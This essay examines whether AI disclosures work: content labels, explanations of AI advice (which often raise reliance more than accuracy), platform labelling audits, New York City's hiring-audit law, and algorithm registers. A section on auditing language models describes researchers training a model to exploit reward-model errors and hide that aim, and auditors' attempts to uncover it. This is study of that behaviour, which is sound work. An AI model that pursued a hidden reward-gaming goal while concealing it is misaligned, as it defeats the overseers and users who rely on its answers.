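The experiments on images probably overstate the effect of labels in ordinary use. Höltervennhoff's participants were told to look for false claims, and Pawelczyk's had to decide whether each event was real, a question few people ask while scrolling. Wittenberg's participants had just one post to look at, yet some admitted they had missed the label at first. All three experiments also left out the likes and comments that help people decide what to believe on a real platform. And people who see hundreds of labels a week may stop paying attention to them, which an experiment with a dozen posts can't detect.

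*A Policy Playbook to Inoculate the Public Against AI Text Falsehoods* (Valenzuela and Herasimenka, 2026) describes a meta-analysis of 60 results from more than 33,000 participants, mostly in the United States and Western Europe. The effect of labels varied widely with their wording, timing and source, and poorly designed labels could have no effect or backfire. Brief explanations of how AI makes content and why it can be wrong worked more consistently when people saw them before any misinformation. These explanations reduced the misinformation's credibility by 0.17 to 0.43 standard deviations.

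The samples also leave out many of the people whom legislators most want to protect. Pawelczyk's participants had an average age of 31, and only four of the 877 were 65 or over. Age may matter a great deal, because older readers in Gallegos's experiment were the only group that responded less favourably to a message when it had an AI label than when it had a human one.

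## Whether explanations improve decisions or only raise reliance

People who design explanations of AI advice usually want to change decisions as well as beliefs. Ideally, a loan officer who reads why an AI flagged a borrower will follow its advice more often when it is right and less often when it is wrong. In experiments, explanations often make people follow the advice more whether it is right or wrong.

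### How the experiments work

Researchers usually give three groups of people the same cases, whose outcomes are known, such as whether a past borrower repaid a loan. One group decides alone, another sees the AI's answer, and a third sees the answer with an explanation. Comparing the third group with the people who decided alone measures the combined benefit of the AI and the explanation. Comparing it with the people who saw only the AI's answer isolates the benefit of the explanation.

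The better experiments also split the results by whether the AI was right, because overall accuracy can be misleading. Suppose a decision has two possible answers and the AI is right in a share $p$ of cases. If people follow it at a rate $f_R$ when it is right and $f_W$ when it is wrong, their accuracy is

$$A=p\,f_R+(1-p)(1-f_W)$$

If an explanation makes people more likely to follow the AI by $\delta$, both when it is right and when it is wrong, accuracy changes by $(2p-1)\delta$, where $p$ is the share of cases the AI gets right. Accuracy therefore rises whenever the AI is right more than half the time. For example, if the AI is right in 75% of cases and an explanation makes people 10 percentage points more likely to follow it in every case, accuracy rises by 5 points, even though people are no better at spotting the AI's mistakes. A notice asking people to trust the AI would produce the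 same gain if it raised reliance by the same amount.

### More trust, hardly more accuracy

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined 33 experiments on decisions with two possible answers (XAI is short for explainable AI). People given AI advice with an explanation were 0.52 standard deviations more accurate than people who decided alone, a moderate gain, but only 0.09 more accurate than people given the advice without an explanation. A randomly chosen person with advice and an explanation would beat someone deciding alone about 64% of the time, and someone with only the advice about 53% of the time. The two comparisons draw on partly different experiments, so the difference between them isn't the exact value of the advice, but most of the benefit clearly comes from the AI's answer.

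The gain from explanations is also smaller in better experiments. Haag rated each experiment's risk of bias, based on problems such as unclear assignment of participants to groups or excluding more than a tenth of participants from the analysis. Explanations added 0.28 standard deviations in the experiments with a high risk of bias and 0.11 in those with some concerns. In the experiments with the lowest risk, they added 0.05, which is not distinguishable from zero, and the upper end of the confidence interval is only 0.14.

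The form of the explanation made no clear difference. Lists of influential factors added 0.11, similar past cases 0.07 and counterfactuals nothing (−0.02), but these differences could be due to chance. Haag left out experiments in which people saw explanations only after each decision, so the meta-analysis doesn't show whether people learn from explanations over time.

Explanations are more dependably linked to trust. *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) combined 90 studies and found a moderate positive correlation between a system's explainability and people's trust in it. Two-thirds of the studies measured trust by questionnaire. Some of the correlation may run the other way, since people who already trust a system may rate it as easy to understand. Trust can also have little to do with the explanation. Atf and Lewis describe a project in Vienna in which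 residents appreciated a detailed account of how an app calculated their carbon footprint, but trusted the app mainly because researchers, not a company, had made it.

Explaining an AI's answers doesn't make them more accurate, so the extra trust is warranted only if people trusted the system too little before. If explanations raise trust but barely improve the accuracy of people's decisions, there are two likely reasons. People may say they trust the system more without acting on it. Or they may follow it more often, including when it is wrong, which cancels much of the benefit of following its correct answers. Haag's averages can't separate these possibilities, but experiments that split cases by whether the AI was right can help.

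The gain in accuracy is so small that people who skip explanations may not be undervaluing them. A loan officer who skips an explanation that would improve accuracy by a twentieth of a standard deviation loses very little, and the time saved may be worth more. This reasoning doesn't apply to a refused applicant, because the participants in Haag's experiments were making decisions and had no reason to contest them.

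### Medical students and a fallible adviser

In *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested AI explanations on 257 medical students. An undated full draft, *AI Transparency Paradox*, describes the procedure. For each of 15 cases, students divided 100 points among five possible diagnoses, then did so again after seeing advice from GPT-4o. About half the students saw only the AI's recommendation, while the others also saw its clinical reasons, such as pain in the lower right abdomen and a raised white blood cell count. Accuracy here means the share of points a student finally gave to the correct diagnosis, and more accurate students earned more money.

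The AI was right in 73% of cases. In these, explanations raised accuracy by 6.3 points, from 87.4% to 93.7%. When the AI was wrong, they lowered it by 4.9 points, from 14.3% to 9.4%. The average effect was therefore a gain:

$$0.73\times 6.3-0.27\times 4.9\approx 3.3$$

The gain would be smaller with a less accurate AI. If the two effects stayed the same, it would disappear at an accuracy of about 44%, the value of $p$ where $6.3p=4.9(1-p)$. The effects would probably change, though, because doctors who kept seeing bad advice might stop following it. The effect sizes are also a little uncertain, because the draft's opening summary gives 4.3 and 4.6 points instead of 6.3 and 4.9. Those figures would make the average gain 1.9 points and the break-even accuracy 52%.

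The draft also divides the cases by whether the student's own first diagnosis was right.

| Student's first diagnosis | AI's advice | Final accuracy with advice alone | Final accuracy with an explanation | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 96.2% | 96.8% | +0.6 |
| Wrong | Right | 74.6% | 88.4% | +13.8 |
| Right | Wrong | 35.7% | 21.3% | −14.4 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 4.9% | 3.6% | −1.3 |

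Explanations had the largest effect when the AI's advice conflicted with the student's own diagnosis. They led students to abandon right and wrong answers to almost the same degree. Khanna and colleagues attribute this to the AI's ability to write equally persuasive explanations for good and bad advice.

They also estimated how accurate the students took the AI to be, based on how far they moved their points. Suppose a student gives a diagnosis a probability $q$ before the AI recommends it. If the AI is right with probability $\mu$ and spreads its errors evenly over the other four diagnoses, the student's new probability should be

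$$\frac{q\mu}{q\mu+(1-q)(1-\mu)/4}$$

A student who starts with 20 points on each diagnosis should therefore end with 73 on the AI's choice. Someone who ends with 86 is treating the AI as if it were right 86% of the time. Averaged over all cases, the draft's figures imply that students treated the AI as about 82% accurate when it gave no explanation and 86% accurate when it did. They trusted it too much even without explanations, and explanations increased that trust. Part of the increase may have been justified, because the formula counts only the recommendation as new information, while clinical reasons can also remind a student of medical knowledge. But the losses on wrong advice mean that students also believed reasons they should have rejected.

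Students did somewhat better when the AI showed its uncertainty by giving probabilities for several diagnoses instead of a single recommendation. When the AI's advice was wrong and came without explanations, students who saw probabilities were accurate 18.2% of the time, compared with 10.4% for those who saw one diagnosis. With explanations, the figures were 11.6% and 7.3%, so the advantage of seeing probabilities was smaller. If a hospital adds both features to its software, the explanations may cancel part of the benefit of showing probabilities.

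In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), 85 doctors and medical students each examined 80 chest X-rays with an AI's help. Explanations improved their performance when the AI and its explanation were both right or both wrong. They did worse when the AI was right but its explanation contained many errors. They also did worse when the AI was wrong but its explanation was correct, because true statements about the X-ray made the wrong conclusion more believable. A rule requiring accurate explanations would not prevent this second problem.

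*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites a study of 457 clinicians diagnosing acute respiratory failure, in which a biased AI with explanations lowered diagnostic accuracy by 9.1 points. That figure measures the combined effect of the biased AI and its explanations, so it doesn't show that the explanations themselves reduced accuracy. But the explanations didn't alert the clinicians to the bias, and exposing bias is one of the main reasons for requiring them.

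### Whether to explain only some advice

Khanna and colleagues conclude that AI systems should explain only some of their advice. They estimate that selective explanation would be worth $2.59 billion a year in healthcare, compared with $1.82 billion for explaining every recommendation. In a similar comparison in their draft, they assume 500 million AI-assisted diagnoses a year and a cost of $11,000 per error. Under one selective policy, the system gives reasons only when its confidence is above 85%, which covers 45% of cases. The AI is right in 91% of those cases.

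The experiment's main results don't support explaining only confident advice. If the AI is right in 73% of all cases and 91% of the confident ones, it must be right in about 58% of the rest. That is above the break-even point of 44%, so explanations should help there too. If explanations always raise accuracy by 6.3 points when the advice is right and lower it by 4.9 points when it is wrong, explaining only confident advice would raise average accuracy by 2.4 points, compared with 3.3 points from explaining everything. The draft gets a gain of 3.8 points for the selective policy by assuming that it keeps nearly all the benefit on correct advice, although it leaves more than two-fifths of that advice unexplained. That assumption could hold only if explanations help far more when the AI is confident.

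Another of the draft's policies gives explanations only to less skilled doctors. The case for it is somewhat better, because explanations did little on average for the most skilled quarter of students. These students gained 4.2 points when the AI was right and lost 10.0 when it was wrong. Since the AI was right 73% of the time, they gained 0.4 points on average, although the draft lists a loss of 2.0. The time spent reading explanations could easily outweigh so small a benefit. However, a hospital would need to measure skill directly, because confidence is a poor measure of it. Among the more skilled half of students, those who were unsure of themselves lost the most from explanations of wrong advice (12.4 points), so offering explanations to doctors who feel uncertain would reach those most easily misled.

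The dollar values deserve little weight. Multiplying 500 million diagnoses by $11,000 and by the draft's 3.2-point gain from universal explanation gives $176 billion, a hundred times the draft's $1.76 billion. More importantly, the calculation counts every added point on the right diagnosis as a fraction of an avoided error, but a student who moves from 87 to 94 points on appendicitis would have chosen the right diagnosis either way.

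A hospital that can tell when the AI is likely to be wrong would usually limit the damage better by withholding the advice, or at least warning the doctor about it, than by withholding the explanation.

### Persuasive reasons

Written rationales had a similar effect on people doing real screening work as on Khanna's students in a laboratory exercise. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) describes a field experiment with MIT Solve, which funds entrepreneurs working on social problems. In the experiment, 228 evaluators screened 48 proposals in a global health competition and made 3,002 decisions about which should advance. Some evaluators decided alone, some saw a language model's recommendation, and some saw the recommendation with a written rationale.

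Lane and colleagues found that evaluators with AI help were 19% more likely to agree with its recommendations, especially when it recommended rejection. Adding rationales raised compliance further but did not improve decisions more than the recommendation alone did. Evaluators complied more when a rationale was persuasive and consistent across criteria. The researchers also saw signs that rationales led evaluators to reject more unconventional proposals with high potential.

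Versions of this research differ on whether advice with rationales was better than no AI. In the 2025 version, AI recommendations improved screening both with and without rationales. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, reports on a newer version in which only recommendations without rationales improved quality. In that version, rationales led evaluators to reject more proposals that an independent expert panel would have advanced. The panel's judgement is a reasonable but imperfect standard, since nobody will know for years which proposals would have succeeded.

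Making an explanation more persuasive doesn't seem to improve decisions. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, had 320 people predict whether someone earned above a certain income or whether a student passed a course. GPT-4o supplied a prediction, either alone or with a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. The explanations made people follow the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong, and had no detectable effect on the accuracy of their decisions. This happened even though participants learned after every decision whether they had been right.

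Marusich's experiment found no detectable effect of explanations on accuracy, but it could easily have missed a small one. The AI was right about 70% of the time, so if explanations made people 5 percentage points more likely to follow it, whether it was right or wrong, accuracy would rise by only 2 points. The result therefore fits well with a general increase in reliance, and less well with the idea that explanations help people tell good predictions from bad ones.

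Explanations that sound like reasons but contain nothing useful can still increase trust (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*). Malin Eiband and colleagues studied these "placebic" explanations in 2019. The sentence about "data from lemonade stands" that made people pay more for an AI's advice worked in much the same way. Language models can now write a fluent, specific rationale for any conclusion, which makes empty explanations harder to recognise.

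### Explanations that people can check

Some researchers reply that these experiments used the wrong kind of explanation. In 2023, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues argued that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the benefit of catching a mistake. They tested this with mazes. A large maze takes a long time to solve, but if the AI draws its route, anyone can quickly see whether the line crosses a wall. Explanations reduced overreliance when they made checking much easier than solving the maze unaided. In 2024, Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld similarly argued that explanations rarely help people outperform the AI because they rarely let people verify its answer.

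The argument fits the theory of information value. Suppose a loan officer loses 10 units of value by acting on a wrong answer from an AI, and checking always reveals whether the answer is wrong. If the AI errs in 27% of cases, checking is worth 2.7. If checking takes effort worth 4, the officer will sensibly skip it. An explanation that cuts the effort to 2 makes checking worthwhile. But the same explanation may make the officer trust the AI more. If the officer comes to believe that the AI errs only 14% of the time, as Khanna's students in effect did, checking seems to be worth only 1.4, and the officer still skips it. An explanation reduces overreliance only if it lowers the effort of checking by more than it lowers the apparent value of checking.

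The MIT Solve experiment offers some support. *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (2025), an earlier version of the work by Lane and colleagues, reports that rationales made no difference to compliance when the AI recommended rejection on factual grounds that evaluators could check in the application. When the AI based its recommendation on a subjective criterion, rationales raised compliance by 12 percentage points. Experts were affected as much as other evaluators. Evaluators who clicked more while considering a factual objection were more likely to overrule it, particularly when they had a rationale to read. The rationale may have helped them see what to check, although people who already doubted the AI would also have clicked more.

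Mishra and colleagues tested whether more detailed advice from an AI would help people notice its mistakes. In their experiment, 240 people judged whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable. The AI assessed each car from its photographs, from its technical details and from both together. Everyone saw the overall verdict, which was right in 75% of cases, and some also saw the two separate verdicts or written explanations.

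| What participants saw | Followed correct advice | Overruled wrong advice | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict | 68% | 44% | 61.8% |
| Overall and separate verdicts | 72% | 36% | 63.1% |
| Overall verdict with an explanation | 72% | 40% | 63.9% |
| All three verdicts, each with an explanation | 77% | 35% | 66.9% |

Explanations raised accuracy by about three points on average because people followed correct advice more often, but they did not make people better at catching errors. The people with the most information were the most accurate and also the least likely to overrule wrong advice. Even they would have done better by always following the AI, which was right 75% of the time. An employer who cares only about average accuracy might welcome the extra reliance, but one who keeps a person in the process to catch the AI's mistakes should not.

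The separate verdicts changed behaviour only when they agreed. In those cases, people caught 25% of the AI's mistakes, compared with 37.5% when they saw only the overall verdict. Mishra and colleagues had chosen the cars so that the AI was equally accurate whether its separate verdicts agreed or not, so agreement was not evidence that the AI was right. Participants couldn't have known this, and agreement is normally reassuring when it comes from two independent experts. Here, both verdicts came from the same model, which could make the same mistake in both.

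The experiment shows that seeing more of how the AI reached its answer isn't enough to help people catch more errors. It doesn't refute the argument about checking, because the separate verdicts and explanations gave participants no new evidence about the car. A better test would give people something to compare with the AI's answer, such as the recent sale prices of similar cars.

If an AI cites a gap in a borrower's employment as the reason for a warning, a loan officer can check whether the gap existed, but not whether it caused the warning. *Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026) asked eight models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families which three factors had mattered most to their outputs, and compared their answers with the factors' measured influence. The match was inconsistent. In one task, which involved monitoring prompts for risks, the category the models cited most often was not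 the most influential. An officer who disproves the stated reason might therefore overrule a warning that had a sound basis elsewhere in the file. The paper recommends treating such explanations as claims to test.

Explanations should be more useful when the person knows something that the AI does not. In the experiments by Khanna, Marusich and Mishra, participants and the AI had essentially the same information about each case, so participants had few facts of their own to compare with the AI's reasons. In Chan's second experiment, participants had the note about the borrower's training, which the AI lacked, and explanations improved their accuracy. A loan officer can compare such a note with a warning about an employment gap, but not with one about the borrower's "overall risk profile", however well the AI words it. Explanations also help only if people open them, and fewer than half of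 the participants in Chan's main experiment chose to.

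## Who uses disclosures in practice

In experiments, researchers show participants a label or explanation directly. In ordinary life, a disclosure is useful only if a company publishes it, the right person finds it, and that person can act on it. Companies never publish many of these disclosures, so the public has no chance to judge their value.

### Labels that never appear

Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, audited five platforms that had promised to label AI content. In October 2025, it published 516 posts with AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled only 169, about a third. Pinterest did best, at 55%. Google and Meta often missed content from their own AI tools, and TikTok labelled only content made with its in-app tool.

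Platforms mostly detect AI content through metadata, hidden information that an AI tool attaches to a file. The main standard for it comes from C2PA, an industry group. Detection fails if the tool doesn't attach the metadata or the platform doesn't read it, and some platforms read it without showing viewers anything. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* reports that Instagram recognised some images from Meta's AI tool, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not, because Meta marks its images in a way that those platforms don't check.

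Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* repeated the audit in March 2026 with more than 200 new images and videos. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67% of them, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Every platform had improved except Instagram, which labelled 15 of 105 images, or 14%. By the rough estimate from the German experiment, the implied authenticity effect cancels the benefit of labels at a labelling rate of 17%, slightly above Instagram's. Neither figure is precise enough to show that Instagram's labels do harm, but Meta can't assume that they help.

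Ordinary posts disclose AI content only slightly more often than test posts. Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality*, searched TikTok and Instagram in Spain, Germany and Poland for hashtags such as #health and #trump. Two people who could not see any labels independently judged whether each top result contained AI imagery. On TikTok, 58% of the AI content had no label or other disclosure in the first round of searches, and 41% had none ten days later. On Instagram, the researchers found only 13 AI posts, three of which were labelled.

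On TikTok, the people who posted the videos had added all but one of the labels themselves. TikTok was therefore relying almost entirely on users to disclose something that may make others trust them less.

Some of the disclosures were also hard to see. TikTok let creators disclose AI use with a hashtag, which could be buried in a description that viewers had to expand. Instagram often hid its label behind an extra tap in the app and didn't show it on its website at all. In 2024, Meta had already moved its labels for AI-edited images from under the user's name into a menu, according to MediaPost's *Meta To Make Labels For Content Edited, Modified By AI Tools Less*.

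### How often people open a label

Meta's *Labeling AI Content* (2025) provides rare figures on how people respond to AI labels. It covers 29 days in October 2024 and reports how often the "AI info" label loaded on someone's screen and how often someone acted on it, such as by clicking to learn more.

| | Label views | Label actions | Views per action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 380 billion | 26 million | About 14,600 |
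| Instagram | 1 trillion | 60 million | About 16,700 |
| Threads | 150 million | 480,000 | About 310 |

Almost nobody opened any given label, though Meta describes this as "notable user engagement". Dividing by views somewhat overstates users' indifference, because many people scroll past a label without noticing it, and someone who sees several a day has no reason to open them all. But Facebook had about three billion monthly users at the time, so even if each label opening came from a different user, fewer than one user in a hundred opened any during those four weeks. Meta doesn't explain why the rate was so much higher on Threads.

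These figures measure demand for the details behind the label. They are weak evidence about whether people value the label itself, which they can read without tapping. The details mainly explain why the post has a label, for example because the file contained AI metadata. Few viewers could use that information, so ignoring it is mostly sensible.

People sometimes notice when an AI label is missing. In June 2025, two days into a war between Israel and Iran, a Facebook page claiming to be a news source posted an AI-generated video of ruined buildings in Haifa. It got more than 700,000 views. According to the Oversight Board's *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict*, several commenters pointed out that the video was made with AI. Six users reported the post nine times in total, but nobody at Meta reviewed it, and neither did the outside fact-checkers whom Meta's software had alerted. Meta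 could automatically label only still images, so a label on a video depended on the person who uploaded it.

One of the six users appealed to the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions. Meta's policy staff then looked at the video for the first time and decided that it was too late for a label to matter. The Board's questions also led Meta to disable three accounts behind the page, which removed the video. The user who appealed may not have known that the video was fake, since the complaint was about "terrorism acts". The commenters had worked that out for free, but they could not make Meta act, whereas the Board could at least make it answer questions.

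### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, gives the public more information than a label does. It covers software that scores or ranks job applicants and plays a decisive part in hiring or promotion. An employer that uses such software must tell applicants, have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, and publish a summary of the results on its website.

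The audit compares how often the software selects people of each sex and race. If it selects 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women, the women's "impact ratio" is 0.42/0.50, or 0.84. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 only requires employers to publish their ratios and doesn't forbid low ones. According to Consumer Reports' *New Research*, the idea is that job-seekers could read the audits and avoid employers whose software seemed biased against them, and that losing applicants would push employers towards fairer software.

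For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students acted as job-seekers and checked 391 employers' websites about five months after New York City's AI hiring law took effect. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The researchers called the search "challenging, time-consuming and frustrating", as quoted in NYSSCPA's *New York City's Law for Disclosure of AI in Hiring Falls Short* (2024).

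The other 373 employers had not necessarily broken the law. Some may not have used such software, and some may have sent the notices by email. Others may have decided the law didn't apply to them, because it covers a score only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could use identical software and only one would have to publish anything. Each employer makes this judgement for itself, and outsiders can't check it. The researchers call the result "null compliance", meaning that the public can count the employers that comply but not those that don't.

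Employers also have a financial reason to publish nothing. *Null Compliance* puts the highest possible fine at $547,500 a year, but an audit that shows bias could expose an employer to a discrimination lawsuit that costs far more. In 2024, the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had no power to look for violations and depended on complaints, so employers who published nothing faced little risk. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* reports that some employers have avoided the problem by giving up the software.

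In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city had particular trouble spotting violations when employers disclosed nothing, according to the comptroller's newsletter, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a technology firm's blog post, reports that city staff had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the state's auditors found 17.

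University researchers were therefore the first to document the failure, and state auditors confirmed it. Applicants had made only two complaints, but someone who receives no notice has no reason to suspect that software rejected them, so the low number doesn't show that applicants didn't care. Those who did suspect it might not have reached the right office, since city staff correctly directed only three of the auditors' 12 test calls.

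### What experts got from the same documents

Experts might be able to use this kind of information even if the public can't. The New York audits allow a fairly direct test, because in *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) studied the same kind of document that job-seekers were supposed to read. They looked for every audit published between July 2023 and November 2024 and found 116, in 44 reports.

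Six researchers spent hundreds of hours on the work. The city kept no central list of audits, so they searched careers pages, privacy policies and auditors' websites. The reports came in so many formats that the researchers had to copy some of the numbers by hand. Some employers and auditors also overwrote each year's audit by posting the next one at the same web address. No job-seeker would do all this to decide where to apply, and it would be irrational to try.

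But the experts noticed things that a job-seeker would almost certainly miss. The most important was how many applicants had not stated their sex or race, which could change the results. Suppose the software in the earlier example also rejected 20 people who hadn't given their sex. If all 20 were women, it would have selected 42 of 120 women, and their impact ratio would fall from 0.84 to 0.70. That is the worst case, but a reader can't rule it out from the published ratio. Gerchick and colleagues found that such missing data could often put a tool below the 0.8 threshold.

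They also criticised how the audits measure software that scores applicants. The law requires audits to report the share of each group that scored above the median, but employers rarely interview half of all applicants. A tool could place equal shares of men and women above the median and still put very few women in the top 5%, the applicants who get interviews.

Experts can therefore learn more from the same documents. They can also share what they learn, as Gerchick's group did by publishing a combined dataset and a public tracker of the audits.

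Expertise alone wasn't enough, though. The city's reviewers and the state's auditors were both professionals, but one group found 17 times as many problems as the other. The researchers also couldn't tell which employers were breaking the law by publishing nothing. *Auditing Work* (2024), a study of the hired auditors' experiences that Gerchick and colleagues summarise, found that even these auditors had difficulty getting the data they needed. Most employers rent their software, so the vendor holds the data, but the law's duties fall on the employer. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) adds that the city's rules largely leave auditors to settle what access they get to the software and what evidence they collect.

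### Registers and scorecards

A central list would have saved Gerchick's team much of its searching. Some governments publish such lists for their own software. In 2020, Amsterdam and Helsinki opened public algorithm registers that describe what each system does and who is responsible for it. Researchers have studied what these registers contain much more than who reads them, so it is hard to say whether residents use them.

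New York City publishes a yearly inventory of the algorithmic tools its agencies use. The city said the March 2026 edition listed a record number, but state auditors criticised its reliance on agencies to report their own tools (City & State, 2026). Without an independent count, nobody can tell whether a growing list reflects better reporting or more AI. The same problem arises in hiring, but here the state's auditors can demand the agencies' records.

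A journalist could learn from a complete register that a system exists, but not how it treats people. When Lighthouse Reports and *WIRED* investigated a Rotterdam algorithm that ranked welfare recipients by their risk of fraud, they used freedom of information requests to get the model itself. They could then change one fact at a time about an imaginary person and see how the score changed. In 2023, they reported that being a woman, having children or speaking poor Dutch could raise it. They needed the model to learn this, but they had to know it existed before they could request it.

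The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by a team led by Stanford researchers, is the closest thing to a register for companies that develop AI models. It scores each company on 100 yes-or-no questions about what it discloses, such as where its training data came from. The researchers need no special access because they rely on what companies publish or agree to make public. Anyone can use the scores to compare companies without reading all those documents, which few customers would do.

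The index seems to have prompted some disclosure. For the May 2024 edition, companies released new information on an average of 16.6 questions each, and the average score was 58, up from 37 seven months earlier. The average fell to 40 in the December 2025 edition, partly because the index added new questions and companies, so the drop doesn't measure how much individual firms changed. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The researchers suggest that big developers in the middle of the table avoid the embarrassment of a low score but have little reason to aim for a high one.

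The index shows whether a company has answered a question, not whether the answer is true. A company could score well by describing a dangerous model in detail. Someone would need access to the model or the company's records to test the description.

### Reasons that a regulator can check

Since the 1970s, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has required American lenders to give rejected applicants the specific main reasons for the decision or tell them how to request those reasons. The rule applies whether a person or an algorithm made the decision.

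Notices explaining why a lender refused credit can be useful even if most applicants throw them away, because each one commits the lender to a written reason. In 2023, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, found that Citibank staff had singled out credit card applicants whose surnames suggested Armenian descent and hidden this by giving false reasons for refusing them. Citibank had to pay $25.9 million in fines and compensation. People made those decisions, but a regulator could also check the reasons given for an algorithm's decisions by comparing them with how the model scored the applicants.

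An applicant who received a letter giving false but plausible reasons could not have discovered the deception, because that required internal records, which the CFPB could demand. A duty to give reasons therefore protects people partly because a regulator can check those reasons, and much of that protection disappears if the regulator stops checking. The CFPB dropped many of its enforcement cases in 2025.

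### Looking inside a model

An AI system's makers may not know some facts about it, so those facts don't appear in any document. Interpretability researchers try to find them by examining the model itself. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, tested whether experts could do this without knowing what to look for.

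The researchers trained a language model to have a secret aim. Developers often train language models using a reward model, a second system that scores their answers. The researchers first trained the language model on invented documents describing errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these errors and to hide that it was doing so. It also exploited errors it had only encountered in the documents, so it seemed to have learned a general aim of getting high scores from the reward model, regardless of what the user wanted.

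Four teams then had three days to work out what was wrong with the model. Three could examine its internal workings and search its training data, and all three found the hidden aim. The fourth team could only send the model messages and read its replies, as a customer would, and did not find the aim.

The result suggests that access matters, but only one team went without it, and that team may have been unlucky or less skilled. The exercise also doesn't show which kind of access mattered most. The training data included the documents about reward models' errors, so a team could find the answer by searching the data well, without interpretability tools. The kind of access would matter to a regulator because a developer can hand over training data without handing over the model.

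A newer and larger test gives less support to examining a model's internals. *AuditBench* (2026), from a group that includes Marks, contains 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours that it doesn't reveal when asked. The researchers gave an AI agent different tools to find these behaviours. Interpretability tools sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that questioned the model in many different ways. Some tools that produced good evidence on their own didn't help the agent reach the right conclusion. Human experts might use these tools better, though older evidence shows that this isn't guaranteed.

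In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues watched 11 data scientists examine a model with two common tools, including SHAP, which ranks the factors behind a prediction. They then surveyed 197 more. The researchers had planted faults in the data, such as changing some high earners' ages to 38, which made that age look strangely important. Many participants accepted the charts without question or thought up reasons why odd patterns might make sense. Few could accurately describe what the charts showed, and some trusted the tools mainly because they were popular and publicly available.

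These data scientists made much the same mistake as the medical students who believed the AI's fluent reasons for a wrong diagnosis. Training in the subject didn't protect either group. The successful teams in the Anthropic exercise were skilled, but they also knew the model had a fault to look for, and they could test each suspicion in several ways. Kaur's participants were examining what seemed to be an ordinary model. Hiring an expert to sign off on a system may therefore achieve much less than hiring the same expert to find its faults.

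### Which checks need access

| Question | What the checker needs | Who can check now |
|---|---|---|
| Does a platform label AI content? | An account and some test posts | Journalists and researchers |
| Has an employer published its bias audit? | A list of employers that have to publish one | Nobody reliably, because no such list exists |
| Are the figures in the audit sound? | Applicants' data, usually from the software vendor | The auditor that the employer pays |
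| Did a lender give its real reasons? | The scoring model and internal records | Financial regulators |
| Does a language model have a hidden aim? | Often its training data or internal workings | The developer and anyone it lets in |
| Did the system misread this person's circumstances? | Facts that only the person may know | The person affected |

The first two questions can be answered with public information alone, and governments could make them much easier to answer at little cost. New York could require employers to send every audit to a central archive and to declare whether they use hiring software at all. The city could then prosecute employers for false declarations, whereas an employer that says nothing may now be acting legally.

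Auditors and regulators need access that companies won't always give voluntarily. An auditor chosen and paid by the employer also has a reason to overlook problems. Financial regulators are in a better position because they can demand records that lenders would prefer to keep private. No comparable inspector has routine access to hiring software in New York. The audits there don't cover discrimination by age or disability, so an older applicant whom the software rejects can't learn from them how it treats people her age.

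No intermediary can answer the last question for the reader. A regulator with the complete model and every loan file could find that a lender's system marked a borrower down for a gap in employment, but not that she was training during that time. Nobody is likely to correct the mistake unless she reads the explanation and notices it.

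## What food labelling shows

AI disclosure laws are recent, but governments have required labels on packaged food for decades. Food is a useful comparison because, as with AI, people can't see the property that matters. A shopper can't taste how much trans fat is in a biscuit, and any harm to the heart may take years to appear. A job applicant can't tell from a rejection email whether the employer's software is biased. Researchers have also measured how food labelling laws affect what shoppers buy and what manufacturers put in their products, whereas most studies of AI labels measure only what participants say or click.

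### Small changes in what people choose

Clarke, Pechey and colleagues (2025), in *Calorie (energy) labelling for changing selection and consumption of food or alcohol*, reviewed 25 studies for Cochrane, which produces systematic reviews of health evidence. Most of the studies took place in real restaurants, cafeterias and supermarkets. In the 16 randomised studies that measured what people selected, calorie labels cut the energy in an average 600-kilocalorie meal by 11 kilocalories (1.8%). The true reduction is probably between 6 and 15 kilocalories. People may also have eaten 35 fewer kilocalories, but the reviewers have little confidence in that result because most of the evidence comes from short laboratory studies.

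The effect of menu labels on food selection is only 0.06 standard deviations, about as small as the gain in accuracy from explanations of AI advice in Haag's meta-analysis. Clarke and colleagues still think it could matter for public health, since a menu label reaches millions of people and takes almost no effort to read.

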